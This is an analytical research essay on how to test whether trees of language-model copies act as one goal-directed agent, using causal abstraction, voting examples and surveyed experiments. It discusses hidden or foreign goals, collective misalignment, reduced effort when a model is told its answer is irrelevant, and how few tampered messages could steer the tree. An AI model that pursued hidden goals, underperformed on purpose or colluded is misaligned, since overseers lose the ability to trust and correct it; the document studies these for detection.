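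With the shared mechanism in place, the tester can see the copies' rule respond to the new law, but the second cut-off condition now gives the wrong answer. To cut one copy off from its effects, the tester makes the member above ignore the reports it receives, which silences three copies. The shared rule still responds to the law because the other 240 votes count. Testing each copy in turn would therefore suggest that none is making a decision.

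The tester can fix this by cutting off all 243 votes together. The rule then no longer responds, so the reversibility of the city's choice correctly counts as its goal. The correctness theorem doesn't cover this version, because Kenton and colleagues give each variable its own mechanism.

*Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) describes an alternative that avoids the problem by treating the shared strategy as a single decision and each copy's vote as a chance event that follows from it. Cutting off the decision then cuts off every copy, and the original conditions work. But a tester who draws the graph this way has already assumed that the copies make one decision, so the method can't discover whether they do. With either repair, the tree counts as one agent whenever its shared rule responds to the city's outcome.

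This verdict isn't entirely an artefact, because sharing a policy can change what the tree does. A team of different people who all vote for the permanent option may stay stuck, since none of them can change the result alone. If 243 copies are stuck in the same way, one change to their shared policy can change every vote. Training that rewards the final result can produce that change, but a copy that considers only the effect of its own vote would have no reason to switch.

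### Frozen copies and the process that made them

A thermostat switches on a heater when a room is cold. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on in the cold. The thermostat alone is therefore not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the altered heater.

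They treat reinforcement learning in the same way. The training process adapts to its environment, but the finished policy generally doesn't, because its parameters no longer change. They think the relevant system for detecting goal-directed behaviour often includes the process that created it.

This matters least for a tree with human members. People usually adapt when told that their actions have new consequences, and telling them is easy. In amplification, though, each member may see only one small question, so a change in the law will affect the answers only if a question mentions it or a member hears about it in some other way.

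Frozen language models are a less clear case, because they can't learn from results but can respond to new information in a prompt. A copy whose prompt says that leases are now binding may well recommend a sale. Whether its decision rule has changed depends on what we count as the rule's input. If the input is the whole prompt, the rule hasn't changed, because the same model would always have given that answer to that prompt. If the input is only the question about the building, the rule has changed. The same ambiguity exists for people. Someone's behaviour could follow a fixed rule from everything they have ever heard to what they do next, and we would still say that they adapted to the news.

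Kenton and colleagues show how one description turns into the other, using the example of a program that repeatedly chooses an option and receives a reward. In a graph of two rounds, the program observes the first reward and adjusts its next choice. If the modeller leaves out the first round, the graph has a direct arrow from the mechanism that sets the rewards to the program's later rule. Similarly, if the tester doesn't count the notice as one of the copies' inputs, the graph shows the law affecting their rule directly, and a tree of frozen copies can pass the test.

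If nobody tells the frozen copies about the law, the tree fails the test. This failure isn't very reassuring, because a tree trained when leases were reversible could keep recommending them persuasively long after they became permanent. A tester would have to train a second tree under the new law and compare the two to find out what the first tree was trained to achieve.

The full loop of amplification and training raises another problem because the model learns by imitating answers. If training instead rewarded reversible choices, it would respond once the results changed. Imitation responds only if a person or a copy in the loop learns about the change and answers differently, so that the next model can learn the new answers. The loop as a whole may then count as an agent, but its goal might just be that of its human overseers. To check, a tester could keep the overseers from learning about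 the law. If the answers still adapted, something else in the loop would have to be responding to it.

Training can also introduce adaptation that the designers wanted to prevent. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommender system that maximises predicted clicks instead of actual ones, so that it has no incentive to change its users' opinions. But if the designers fit the predictions to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the predictions, and therefore what the system recommends. A tree trained to maximise an asker's predicted approval could similarly come to depend on how easily askers are persuaded.

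A tester who leaves the training process outside the boundary, as seemed sensible when looking for foreign goals, has to use the prompt to tell the tree that the consequences of its answers have changed. The verdict then depends on whether the tester counts that information as part of the input.

### Which variables count as mechanisms

MacDermott and colleagues, who devised the entropy-based score, make a general form of this criticism, objecting that the definition of an agent relies on mechanism variables without explaining what makes a variable a mechanism. In their own mouse example, the mouse sees where the cheese is before it moves. A modeller can treat the cheese's location as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes or as a mechanism to which the mouse's decision rule responds. The causal structure is essentially the same either way, but Kenton and colleagues' method identifies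 an agent only when the location is treated as a mechanism.

Kenton and colleagues offer a partial answer in their account of repeated rounds. If the cheese's location varies from one round to the next, they treat the location as an ordinary variable and where the cheese tends to be as a mechanism. This works well for a mouse that learns between rounds, but less well for copies that start afresh with every question and so have no earlier rounds to learn from.

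MacDermott and colleagues also object that the method gives only a yes-or-no answer, although goal-directedness comes in degrees. They add that the method is theoretical, whereas their own score is straightforward to compute. They acknowledge that their score may not hold in new circumstances. They suggest that measuring it under interventions might distinguish true goals from goals that happen to fit the observed behaviour, but leave this for future work.

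The tester could combine the two approaches on the example tree by fitting the competence parameter β to the answers under the old law and leaving it unchanged under the new one. Recalculating the score under the new law would not be enough. The tree with the habitual word would still score 0.564 for reversibility, because the score treats avoiding an outcome and pursuing it as equally goal-directed.

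If the copies follow reversibility, the tree's score under the new law is again 0.564. If they follow the word "lease", the tree recommends a lease 97 percent of the time, while a sale has a 97 percent probability under the goal. The score is then −2.76, which means the goal predicts the answers much worse than a coin toss would. The calculation gives a degree rather than a yes or no, and its result doesn't depend on whether the tester calls the law a mechanism.

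The tree's score depends on whether its copies have heard about the law. If each copy that follows reversibility had a 75 percent chance of hearing about it, the score would fall to about 0.06. At 50 percent, it would be −1.10, even though every copy would still lean towards whatever it believed the city could undo.

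## Checking whether a one-agent model is faithful to the members

A tree can adapt as a whole without behaving exactly as a single agent would. A tester can check whether a tree behaves like a single agent by building a one-agent model and a model of the members, making matching changes to both, and comparing the results. Researchers developed this kind of comparison partly to settle a puzzle about actor-critic learning, in which the actor and critic together act to raise the reward although neither has that goal on its own.

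### One system drawn as two agents and as one

Kenton and colleagues analyse a single-step version. The critic chooses Q, a list of ratings for every available action. The actor chooses an action, A, which affects the state of the world, S, and the state determines the reward, R. The actor's utility is the critic's rating of the chosen action, Y. The critic's utility is −(R − Y)², so the critic does best when its ratings match the rewards.

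Suppose a robot can push a door or wait. The door opens with probability 0.7 if the robot pushes and 0.2 if it waits. The robot gets a reward with probability 0.9 if the door is open and 0.1 if it is shut. An accurate critic rates pushing at 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 and waiting at 0.26, so the actor pushes. If the experimenter then swaps the two reward probabilities, the ratings become 0.34 for pushing and 0.74 for waiting, so the actor waits.

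Kenton and colleagues' method for discovering agents identifies two here, the critic and the actor. The critic's rule responds to changes in how the robot's actions affect the door. The actor's rule responds to those changes only through the critic's rule, so it stays the same if the experimenter holds the critic's rule fixed.

In 2019, Paul Christiano privately questioned whether such graphs are reliable, because an apparently reasonable graph of this system gives the wrong answer. That graph treats the critic as the only agent and the actor as part of the environment. Researchers use these graphs to identify what a system has an incentive to control. *MONA* (2025), a paper on a training method that limits some kinds of reward hacking, gives the usual criterion for a graph with one decision. The system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if a path of arrows runs from the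 decision through that variable to a utility. The critic's ratings affect its utility only through Y, and that path doesn't include the door or the reward. The criterion therefore implies that the system isn't trying to influence the door or the reward, although it plainly is.

Kenton and colleagues replied that the graph is wrong because it doesn't treat the actor as an agent. The correct graph has two agents, so a criterion for one decision doesn't apply to it. They also drew a simpler graph, A → S → R, with a single agent whose utility is the reward. The path in this graph does pass through the door, so the criterion gives the expected answer. But they didn't justify replacing two agents with one. In an online discussion of their paper, Kenton said he expected that simplifying a graph would usually preserve whether it contains any agents, though not how many, but he had no results to prove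 it.

### When a simpler causal model is faithful

Causal abstraction provides the missing argument. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) illustrates it with 99 people voting on a proposition. The campaign for the proposition can run one, both or neither of two advertisements. A detailed model has a variable for each vote. A simpler model divides the voters into three groups of 33, whose members respond to the advertisements in the same way, and records only each group's total and which side won.

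We can predict an advertisement's effect on the vote total by running it in the detailed model and adding up the votes, or by running it directly in the simpler model. If both methods give the same probabilities for every permitted intervention, the simpler model is an *exact transformation* of the detailed one. The only permitted interventions here are the advertisements. Forcing voter 3 to vote yes, for example, has no clear counterpart in the simpler model, which has no variable for voter 3.

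Beckers and Halpern consider this definition too permissive because the modeller chooses the translations of states and interventions separately, and a convenient choice can hide real differences between the models. In their stricter definitions, the translation of states determines the translation of interventions. They expect the most useful version to be *constructive abstraction*, in which each variable of the simpler model summarises a separate block of variables in the detailed model. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) illustrates constructive abstraction with the same grouped voters.

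### Adding agents to the simpler model

Jørgensen and colleagues extend these ideas to systems that contain agents. They start with a *rationality relation*, which specifies which decision rules are acceptable in each context for an agent with a given utility. A context is a setting of all the other mechanisms, including other agents' decision rules. Under *best response*, the acceptable rules are those with the highest average utility in the context. Part of a system is an agent, relative to a utility and a rationality relation, if it adopts an acceptable rule in every context.

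Anything counts as an agent if its utility is constant, so Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent *non-trivial* only if its behaviour, given what it observes, differs between at least two contexts. This excludes a rock, but a tree with a constant utility would still count as a non-trivial agent if it changed its advice in the wrong direction after a new law. The tester therefore needs to check that the behaviour changes and also specify a utility that makes some behaviour unacceptable.

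The tester matches each variable in the simpler model to one or more variables in the detailed model, without overlaps. Some detailed variables can be left out. The tester then specifies how to translate values and interventions on mechanisms, and may leave some interventions untranslated. The simpler model is a *mechanised abstraction* if both models give the same results without any intervention, under every translated intervention, and under every combination of translated interventions. The abstraction is *strong* if every setting of the simpler model's mechanisms corresponds to something an experimenter could do in the detailed model.

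For the actor-critic system, the simpler model keeps the action, state and reward but leaves out the critic. Whatever the probabilities are, an accurate critic's ratings equal the expected rewards, so the actor, which picks the highest-rated action, makes the same choice as a single agent maximising the reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the simpler model is a strong abstraction, and that its one decision is always a best response with the reward as utility. This justifies applying the single-decision criterion to the simpler graph, and solves the puzzle.

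The proof assumes that the critic becomes accurate again after every change. Suppose the experimenter freezes the critic's ratings and then starts rewarding shut doors. The robot keeps pushing and is rewarded 34 percent of the time, whereas the one-agent model predicts that it will wait and be rewarded 74 percent of the time. This doesn't count against the abstraction, because the one-agent model has no variable for the critic, so the tester can't translate freezing the critic into a change to that model. Anyone who might want to freeze the critic needs the two-agent model.

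### A limit on where new agents can appear

These definitions imply the result about groups whose parts never adapt: the decision isn't a non-trivial agent if the abstraction is strong, the parts combined into the decision all have fixed rules, and the translation never merges different inputs to that decision.

The proof compares any two contexts in the simpler model. Because the abstraction is strong, an experimenter can create both in the detailed model. The parts have fixed rules, so they respond to the same inputs in the same way in both contexts. The translation keeps different inputs separate, so the combined decision must also follow the same rule in both contexts and therefore never adapts.

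The condition about merging inputs matters for frozen language models because their rule is fixed only if their input is the whole prompt. The result applies if the simpler model records the whole prompt, but if it records only the question about the building, it merges different prompts and the result doesn't rule out agency.

The proof also seems to need a condition that Jørgensen and colleagues don't state, which is that the simpler model doesn't leave out any adapting part that influences the members. In the tree where a dispatcher chooses the copies' prompt, the tester could match the simpler model's decision to the copies' votes alone and leave out the dispatcher, just as the actor-critic model leaves out the critic. The copies' rules are fixed, and the simpler model needn't merge any inputs that it records. Yet its decision would still adapt, because the dispatcher changes the copies'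 prompt.

Even with that repair, the result rules out very little. It doesn't cover a group in which one member adapts, or a one-agent model that is only approximately right. Jørgensen and colleagues call it a first example and hope for a fuller theory of when collective agency does and doesn't emerge. They suggest such results could help show that AI systems debating each other as a safety measure aren't secretly working towards a common goal.

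### Countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues used the simulation of five countries and 1,000 citizens to see how well one agent can stand in for many voters. Each citizen has the utility

a·q − b·q² − d·Q²,

where q is the pollution from the citizen's own country and Q is the total from all five. Citizens benefit from some pollution at home but dislike the global total, and their values of a, b and d differ. The interventions lower each citizen's a, which starts between 0.35 and 0.65, by up to 0.1. The researchers then calculate a *Nash equilibrium*, in which nobody can do better by changing their own behaviour alone.

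In the simpler model, each country is one agent with a utility of the same form and its own coefficients A, B and D. The best choice for a country is then

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)·Q.

The researchers estimated D/B for each country by changing preferences only in the other countries and measuring how that country responded. For the random-dictator rule, they used an average over the citizens instead. They assumed that changes in citizens' preferences affect A/B but not D/B, and trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to convert those changes into five values of A/B. They then predicted the pollution after 500 new interventions. The table shows the average absolute error, summed over the countries, and compares it with the error from assuming that the interventions have no effect.

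| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Error assuming no effect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% smaller |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% smaller |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% larger |

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule uses payments to give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, then chooses the pollution level with the highest total utility for the country. Adding up utilities of this form gives another utility of the same form, so each country is equivalent to one agent. The remaining error of 0.062 comes from training the network. Compared with that, the error of 0.142 for median voting looks fairly small.

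The random-dictator result is harder to interpret. In each run, each country does exactly what one rational citizen wants, so it behaves like an agent. But the citizen changes from run to run, and no stable goal predicts the result. The measure also compares a single predicted number with a random outcome, so even a model that gave every outcome the right probability could have a large error.

The two successes are weaker evidence of agency than they seem. Setting A/B = 2(q + (D/B)·Q) for each country makes the model reproduce any pollution levels exactly, and the network can use the preferences of all 1,000 citizens to choose all five values. It could therefore fit countries that pursued no goal and set their pollution by a fixed formula, provided the formula was smooth enough to learn. A harder test would set each country's goal using only its own citizens' preferences, then predict how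 it responds when the others change. The researchers' method of estimating D/B is a step toward such a test.

### Different standards of rationality

Whether the one-agent model is faithful can also depend on what counts as rational. In the example of two agents who each choose 0 or 1, the model isn't an abstraction under best response, because the pair can get stuck at 0. It is a strong abstraction under Jørgensen and colleagues' *first-mover rationality*, in which each agent assumes that the other will adapt to its choice.

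This change doesn't guarantee success when copies vote by majority. Suppose three copies all want the reversible option to win. A copy that votes for the permanent option can assume that the other two will outvote it, so either vote satisfies first-mover rationality. If all three make that assumption, they could all vote for the permanent option. The two agents in the original example avoid this because neither can get the better outcome without the other.

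Real systems also make mistakes. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that a rationality relation could accept any rule whose average utility is within a small amount, ε, of the best possible. In the example tree, let the utility be 1 if the city makes the reversible choice and 0 otherwise. The tree falls short of the best policy by 0.028. A single bottom copy, with the others unchanged, falls short by 0.002, because its vote rarely changes the result. With ε set at 0.01, every copy would count as an agent pursuing reversibility, but the whole tree would not.

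Even a copy that always voted for the permanent option would pass, since its votes would cause a shortfall of only 0.005. A tester can correct for this by dividing each shortfall by the most the system could lose through its own choices. The resulting ratios, 0.4 for an ordinary bottom copy and 0.028 for the tree, better reflect how reliably each favours the reversible option.

### Mapping the example tree to one agent

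We now apply the procedure to the example tree, using the version in which the copies lean towards whichever option the city can undo. This application is new. The one-agent model contains the agent's action, the city's choice and whether the city can undo that choice. The root's answer translates directly into the agent's action. If every copy has a lean of p, the agent recommends the reversible option with the probability given by applying 3p² − 2p³ five times, starting from p. That probability rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as p does, so each possible policy corresponds to some lean among the copies.

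The table lists several changes and their counterparts under this translation. At first, leases are reversible and sales are permanent.

| Change among the members | Counterpart in the one-agent model | How often the root recommends the reversible option |
|---|---|---|
| None | None needed | 97% |
| Retrain every copy to a lean of 0.535 | Change the policy to 75% | 75% |
| Make sales reversible and leases permanent, and tell every copy | Make the same change and tell the agent | 97% |
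| Make the root answer "sale" | Set the action to "sale" | 0% |
| Make two of the root's three reports say "sale" | Set the action to "sale" | 0% |
| Make one of those reports say "sale" | None | 81% |
| Make one bottom copy vote for "sale" | None | 96.8% |
| Change the law, but give each copy only a 75% chance of hearing | None | 83% |

Forcing two of the root's reports determines its answer, so the only matching intervention in the one-agent model is to set the answer itself. This gives the right prediction, but someone protecting the tree from tampering also needs to know that an attacker has to control only two messages, or 32 well-placed bottom copies, and the one-agent model can't show that.

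Forcing one report breaks the translation. Suppose the forced report always says "lease". The root then recommends the reversible option 99 percent of the time while leases are reversible, and 81 percent of the time after the law changes. Retraining every copy to a lean of about 0.546 would also produce the 81 percent rate, but it would not reproduce the difference between the two cases. To represent that difference with one agent, the tester would have to give the agent a partiality for the word "lease", although someone only tampered with one message.

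Incomplete news about the law causes a different failure. The obvious one-agent model has a 75 percent chance of hearing about the law. It would recommend the newly reversible option 74 percent of the time, but the tree does so 83 percent of the time because the better-informed copies can outvote the others.

*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) notes that every non-trivial abstraction has such gaps, because some detailed interventions have no equivalent in the simpler model. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops the theory for interpreting neural networks, likewise translates only the interventions that have a counterpart. The gaps matter if the missing interventions include any that the tester cares about.

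A tester who is worried about the root's reports can simplify the tree less, to three agents and a majority vote. Each agent stands for a branch with 81 bottom copies that produces one report, so forcing a report sets that agent's action. Models with 9, 27 or 81 agents work the same way. This fits Kenton's expectation that the number of agents depends on the level of detail.

Beckers and Halpern warn against replacing several variables with their sum if different settings with the same sum have different effects. In the example tree, the permanent option can win or lose with 32 votes, depending on where they are, so a model that records only the total can't predict the root's answer.

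### Whether agency is present or the description is only permissible

If a one-agent model is valid, the tester can treat the tree as one agent without making wrong predictions about the listed interventions. But the model's validity is weak evidence that the tree is an agent if almost any system could pass the same test.

Validity has two parts here. Abstraction justifies treating the members as one unit, and the rationality relation then determines whether that unit is an agent with the proposed goal. A system can pass one part without the other. For example, a model with a single variable that recommends leases 97 percent of the time matches the tree whose copies lean towards the word "lease" out of habit, both before and after the law changes. The abstraction is valid, but the variable doesn't respond to the change as an agent pursuing reversibility would.

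The translation also needs limits. Researchers use causal abstraction to test whether a neural network implements a particular algorithm. They replace part of the network's internal activity with activity from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted translation can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, language models with random weights perfectly matched an algorithm for a language task, although they couldn't do the task.

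They also found that a perfect match required a simpler translation as training progressed. A simple translation is therefore better evidence than a complicated one. A tree of copies has an advantage because its questions and answers are already readable text, and the translation for the example tree is a short formula. The voting study used a neural network with four hidden layers, so more of the match could come from the translation itself.

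A tester can also guarantee success through the choice of interventions. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) shows that if the model itself determines which real actions count as interventions, every causal model that fits the ordinary observations also passes as correct about interventions. For example, a tester who saw the tree fail on incomplete news and then decided that incomplete news wasn't a proper intervention would protect the one-agent model from any possible failure.

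The tester should fix the goal, the translation and the list of interventions before collecting answers. The list should include interventions that would expose a system without the goal, such as telling the copies that the asker will do the opposite of what the root recommends. If the one-agent model predicts the results of many such interventions, and simpler descriptions without a goal do not, the tree is an agent in the behavioural sense that Jørgensen and colleagues use.

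Some researchers would want more than this. In the online discussion, Ryan Carey doubted that there is an objective answer to what counts as a policy, and gave a spinal reflex as a hard case. *Explaining collective agency*, a philosophical paper, argues against treating groups as black boxes and says that their members' beliefs and intentions matter too.

This objection matters in practice for a tree of copies. Suppose one tree adapts because its copies want the city's choice to be reversible, and another adapts because a dispatcher changes its copies' prompts. The same one-agent model could predict how both trees respond to a new law. But if the dispatcher were frozen, the second tree would still recommend leases 97 percent of the time after leases became permanent, while the first tree, which has no dispatcher, would switch to sales. Removing the goal would require retraining the copies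 in the first tree and replacing the dispatcher in the second.

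## Running the tests on trees of language-model calls

In the example tree, the copies lean 60 percent towards reversible options by assumption. In a real tree, where each member is a call to a language model, the tester has to estimate the lean from answers. The wording of a question or a mistake the copies share can easily distort that estimate. Researchers have run related experiments on single language-model agents and on groups of them, but apparently not on trees of copies. The calculations for the example tree are again new.

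### What to log and what to vary

The tester should log the full prompt and answer of every call, along with the model version, the sampling settings and the member's position in the tree.

Option order can create a false preference. Suppose the copies have no preference for reversibility but choose the first option 60 percent of the time. If every question lists the reversible option first, the root will recommend it 97 percent of the time. Reversing the order in half the questions removes the false preference, but the tester should still examine the two orders separately. If the copies recommend the reversible option 70 percent of the time when it comes first and 50 percent when it comes second, they still average 60 percent. But the root recommends it almost always in the first order and half the time in the second, so it averages 75 percent instead of the 97 percent expected if the copies'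 rate were 60 percent in both orders.

The wording of the questions needs similar care. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, move through a grid to a goal square. They reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes makes the task harder, and the model's performance didn't change significantly. The tester could likewise vary the names and descriptions of the two options in the questions about the bus depot.

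Language models choose their words partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called *temperature*. At temperature zero, copies with the same prompt nearly always give the same answer, so we learn little more from 243 calls than from one. At higher temperatures, we can repeat one question to measure how much of the answer is chance, and ask different questions to test whether a preference extends beyond one depot. Arghal and colleagues did both, with ten runs on each of ten random grids for every combination of size and obstacle density. Whole trees need repeating too. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) repeats runs of the same group to test whether early choices redirect the collective result.

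If the higher members are also language models, their instructions are part of the combining rule. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) lists five wordings for the instruction to an agent that merges other agents' answers, and a tester could likewise try several. The tester could also feed the logged bottom-level answers to a program that counts votes exactly, which requires no extra model calls. If the tree's preference disappears in the exact count, it came from the members doing the combining.

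Finally, the tester should log what each member was told about the consequences of its answer, and ask some copies separately what they understood. Telling members that their answers have no effect may also reduce their effort. When Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother", it did worse at building towers of blocks. If members are told that the city has already decided, their answers might likewise stop reflecting changes in the law because they are trying less hard, even if they were never trying to steer the city. To check for this, the tester can give the same notice with a purely factual question about the law. If accuracy falls there too, the test reveals little about goals.

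### The cost of detecting a lean

Suppose the tester wants no more than a 5 percent chance of seeing a lean where there is none, and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. For a copy with lean p, the usual approximation for the number of answers is

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)².

With p = 0.6, this gives 194 answers.

Testing the root takes only six answers. A root that chose by coin toss would give six identical recommendations, in either direction, with probability 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 3.1 percent, which is below the 5 percent limit. Five answers would be too few, because a coin toss would give five identical recommendations 6.3 percent of the time. The example tree recommends the reversible option six times in a row with probability 0.9715⁶ = 84 percent.

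The next table repeats the calculation for weaker leans. It assumes that all 364 members are model calls and that the copies answer independently.

| Copies' lean | Answers needed from one copy | Root's rate | Answers needed from the root | Calls for the root's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 194 | 97% | 6 | 2,184 |
| 0.55 | 783 | 83% | 17 | 6,188 |
| 0.52 | about 4,900 | 65% | about 90 | about 33,000 |

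If questions are scarce, for instance because experts have to write them, a slight lean is easier to detect in the whole tree than in a single copy. If model calls are the main expense, it is better to question a single copy, which costs about one-eleventh as much for a lean of 0.6.

In principle the tester can have both advantages, since each run of the tree also produces 243 bottom votes. But those votes are worth 243 separate answers only if the copies err independently. If the votes of any two copies on the same question have a correlation of ρ, the 243 votes are worth

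243 / (1 + 242ρ)

independent ones. A correlation of 0.1 reduces them to about ten. The tester can check for this by comparing questions. Independent copies with a 60 percent lean would give the reversible option between 54 and 66 percent of the votes on about 95 percent of questions, so a much wider spread means that they share mistakes.

Shared mistakes also make the root's preference harder to detect. The tester would need about 25 root answers if the copies all agreed on half the questions, and 194 if they always agreed. Testing a single copy also takes 194 answers, but getting that many from the root would take more than 70,000 calls.

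Two option orders, five wordings, two combining instructions and three notices about consequences make 60 combinations. Testing them all, with six root answers each, would take 131,040 calls. Randomising the order and wording within each of the six pairings of instruction and notice would be better, because 20 root answers per pairing would take only 43,680 calls.

Some interventions require far fewer new calls than others because most of the answers are already in the log. After changing one of the root's three reports, the tester only has to rerun the root. Changing one bottom vote means rerunning at most the five members above it. Telling every copy about a new law means repeating all 364 calls.

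### Predicting the tree from its members

The tester could also measure the members individually and use the results to calculate what the tree will do. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tried this on simulated social networks of 1,000 agents, all running the same small language model. Each agent learned how many of its contacts had shared a post and decided whether to share it. The researchers also put each such situation to a single agent 200 times to estimate its probability of sharing. These probabilities predicted how posts spread through the network, including roughly how many initial sharers a post needed to spread widely.

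The prediction worked only when it was based on measurements of the agent in the situations it would meet. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had done so. When 20 of 100 had, it shared between 20 and 94 percent of the time, depending on the post. Models that used only the fraction of contacts who had shared treated the two cases as identical and mispredicted the spread.

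The equivalent for the example tree is to question a bottom copy, and then a higher member that has received zero, one, two or three reports in favour of the reversible option. At 200 calls for each of these five situations, this takes 1,000 calls, and the results can in principle predict the behaviour of a tree of any depth. However, 200 answers measure a lean of 0.6 only to within about 0.07. After five rounds of voting, a lean of 0.53 gives a root rate of 72 percent and a lean of 0.67 gives 99.9 percent, so the prediction would be vague. Measuring the lean to within 0.02 takes about 2,300 answers and narrows the predicted root rate to between 94 and 99 percent.

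Measuring the higher members is worthwhile because a language model may not count votes reliably. If each higher member reported the losing option 5 percent of the time, the root would recommend the reversible option 84 percent of the time instead of 97. At an error rate of one in six, voting would no longer strengthen the lean toward the reversible option. A tester who assumed perfect counting would then expect a strong preference in a tree that has only a weak one.

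### Experiments on single agents

Everitt and colleagues' measure compares a model's performance with what its abilities would allow. In March and April 2025, they applied it to eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The models built towers from three to five blocks. In one task they had to find the two tallest blocks from noisy measurements, and in another, divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. A third task added building the towers, with random errors and distracting text, and a fourth combined all of these.

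Most of the models didn't fully use their abilities, especially when gathering information. Every model took fewer measurements of a block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Newer models may well behave differently.

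The method transfers naturally to a tree because a tree already divides its work into subtasks. The finding about measurements suggests that splitting up a question might change how hard the members try. A member asked only "how tall is this block?" might take more care than one thinking about the tower.

Two features transfer less well. Everitt and colleagues tested only goals stated in their prompts, but a foreign goal wouldn't appear in any prompt. They also ran each task 30 times for each number of blocks, which may be enough to measure tower heights but is far too few to detect a slight preference between two options. If a copy chose one option 60 percent of the time, 30 answers would reveal that preference only about 18 percent of the time.

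Arghal and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B's moves became less accurate as grids grew larger and more crowded. They also gave the model grids with two equally short paths to the goal, only one of which contained a useless key, and it picked up the key in 67 percent of runs. They suspect it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Copies of one model would share such an association, and a majority vote among them could strengthen its effect.

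The researchers used *probes* to distinguish mistaken beliefs from a lack of purpose. Probes are small classifiers trained to extract information from a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. A probe reconstructed a rough map of the grid from the activations. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58 percent were right on this map, so many of the model's apparent failures to pursue its goal may have come from mistaken beliefs about the grid. This evidence is only suggestive, because the model's moves overall fitted the real grid (87 percent) better than the reconstructed one (83 percent).

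An earlier attempt used activations to classify goal-directedness itself. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, reasoned that a system rewarded in only a few situations has to plan further ahead. To roughly reproduce this difference, they trained copies of Llama 2 on maths problems, scoring some on every token (a word or part of a word) and others on one random token per answer. A classifier given the models' activations could distinguish the two kinds with more than 70 percent accuracy, and it still ranked them correctly when the models had trained on a different set of problems. The training method therefore leaves a detectable trace, but it is less clear that the trace has much to do with pursuing a goal, since nobody showed that the models scored on one token planned further ahead.

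### Experiments on groups

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure whether a group of language models is more than its members. Ten agents running GPT-4.1 each chose a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all reacted the same way, the total swung back and forth, so they did better by taking different roles.

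One of Riedl's tests asks whether the group's current error predicts its next error better than the members' separate guesses do:

score = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V next).

V is the group's error, Xₖ is agent k's guess relative to an equal share of the target, and I is *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive score means the whole carries information that the parts, taken one at a time, do not. Riedl compared the scores with those from data shuffled so that the agents' identities or the timing of their guesses no longer matched.

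Each of three prompts was given to 200 groups. The plain prompt gave only the rules, the second also gave each agent a personality, and the third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Average scores were above zero under all three. The agents' guesses, taken three at a time, reliably predicted the group's next error only under the third prompt. The success rate didn't differ significantly between the prompts. Three other large models gave similar results, but the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B largely failed to coordinate.

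The evidence for any one group is weak. Only about 3.5 percent of groups individually passed the shuffle test at the 5 percent level, no more than chance would produce, so the finding depends on pooling hundreds of groups. Someone testing a single tree would need to run it many times. Riedl also used only one task, chosen because it rewards complementary roles.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) develops the approach and describes its limits. Parts that always behave alike provide only redundant information. The score counts that information once for each part, so it can be negative even when the parts also interact. A full breakdown into unique, redundant and joint information is intractable for six or more parts. The result also depends on the choice of parts, target and timescale.

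Applying a version of the score to a vote shows that it doesn't measure goals. The parts are the root's three reports, and the target is its answer. If the reports are independent coin tosses, together they determine the answer and so provide 1 bit of information about it. Each report alone provides 0.19 bits, so the score is 1 − 3 × 0.19 = 0.43. In the example tree, which strongly prefers reversible options, the score is only 0.06. If three unbiased reports always agreed, it would be 1 − 3 = −2. The coin-toss tree scores highest despite having no preference at all, because the score measures how the reports combine.

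Other experiments tested for preferences that arise through interaction. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction in a simple coordination game can amplify individual models' biases, introduce new ones or override the models' preferences. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that a population of agents running one model can settle on the opposite of the opinion that model naturally favours, because each agent follows the majority it sees. Changing the model could make the effect disappear.

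These results are a reason to test trees, but they don't apply directly to them. The agents in such populations react to one another repeatedly, while the copies at the bottom of the example tree never see each other's votes. Conformity could arise only through the higher members, who see three reports at once, unless the tree were built to let copies at the same level talk.

### Activations and messages

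A probe reads the activations of one member, but part of a tree's state is in the messages between members. When the root receives two reports for a lease and one for a sale, its activations can't show how many of the 243 copies voted for the lease, because that information never reached it. A probe on the root could therefore miss whatever produced the tree's preference.

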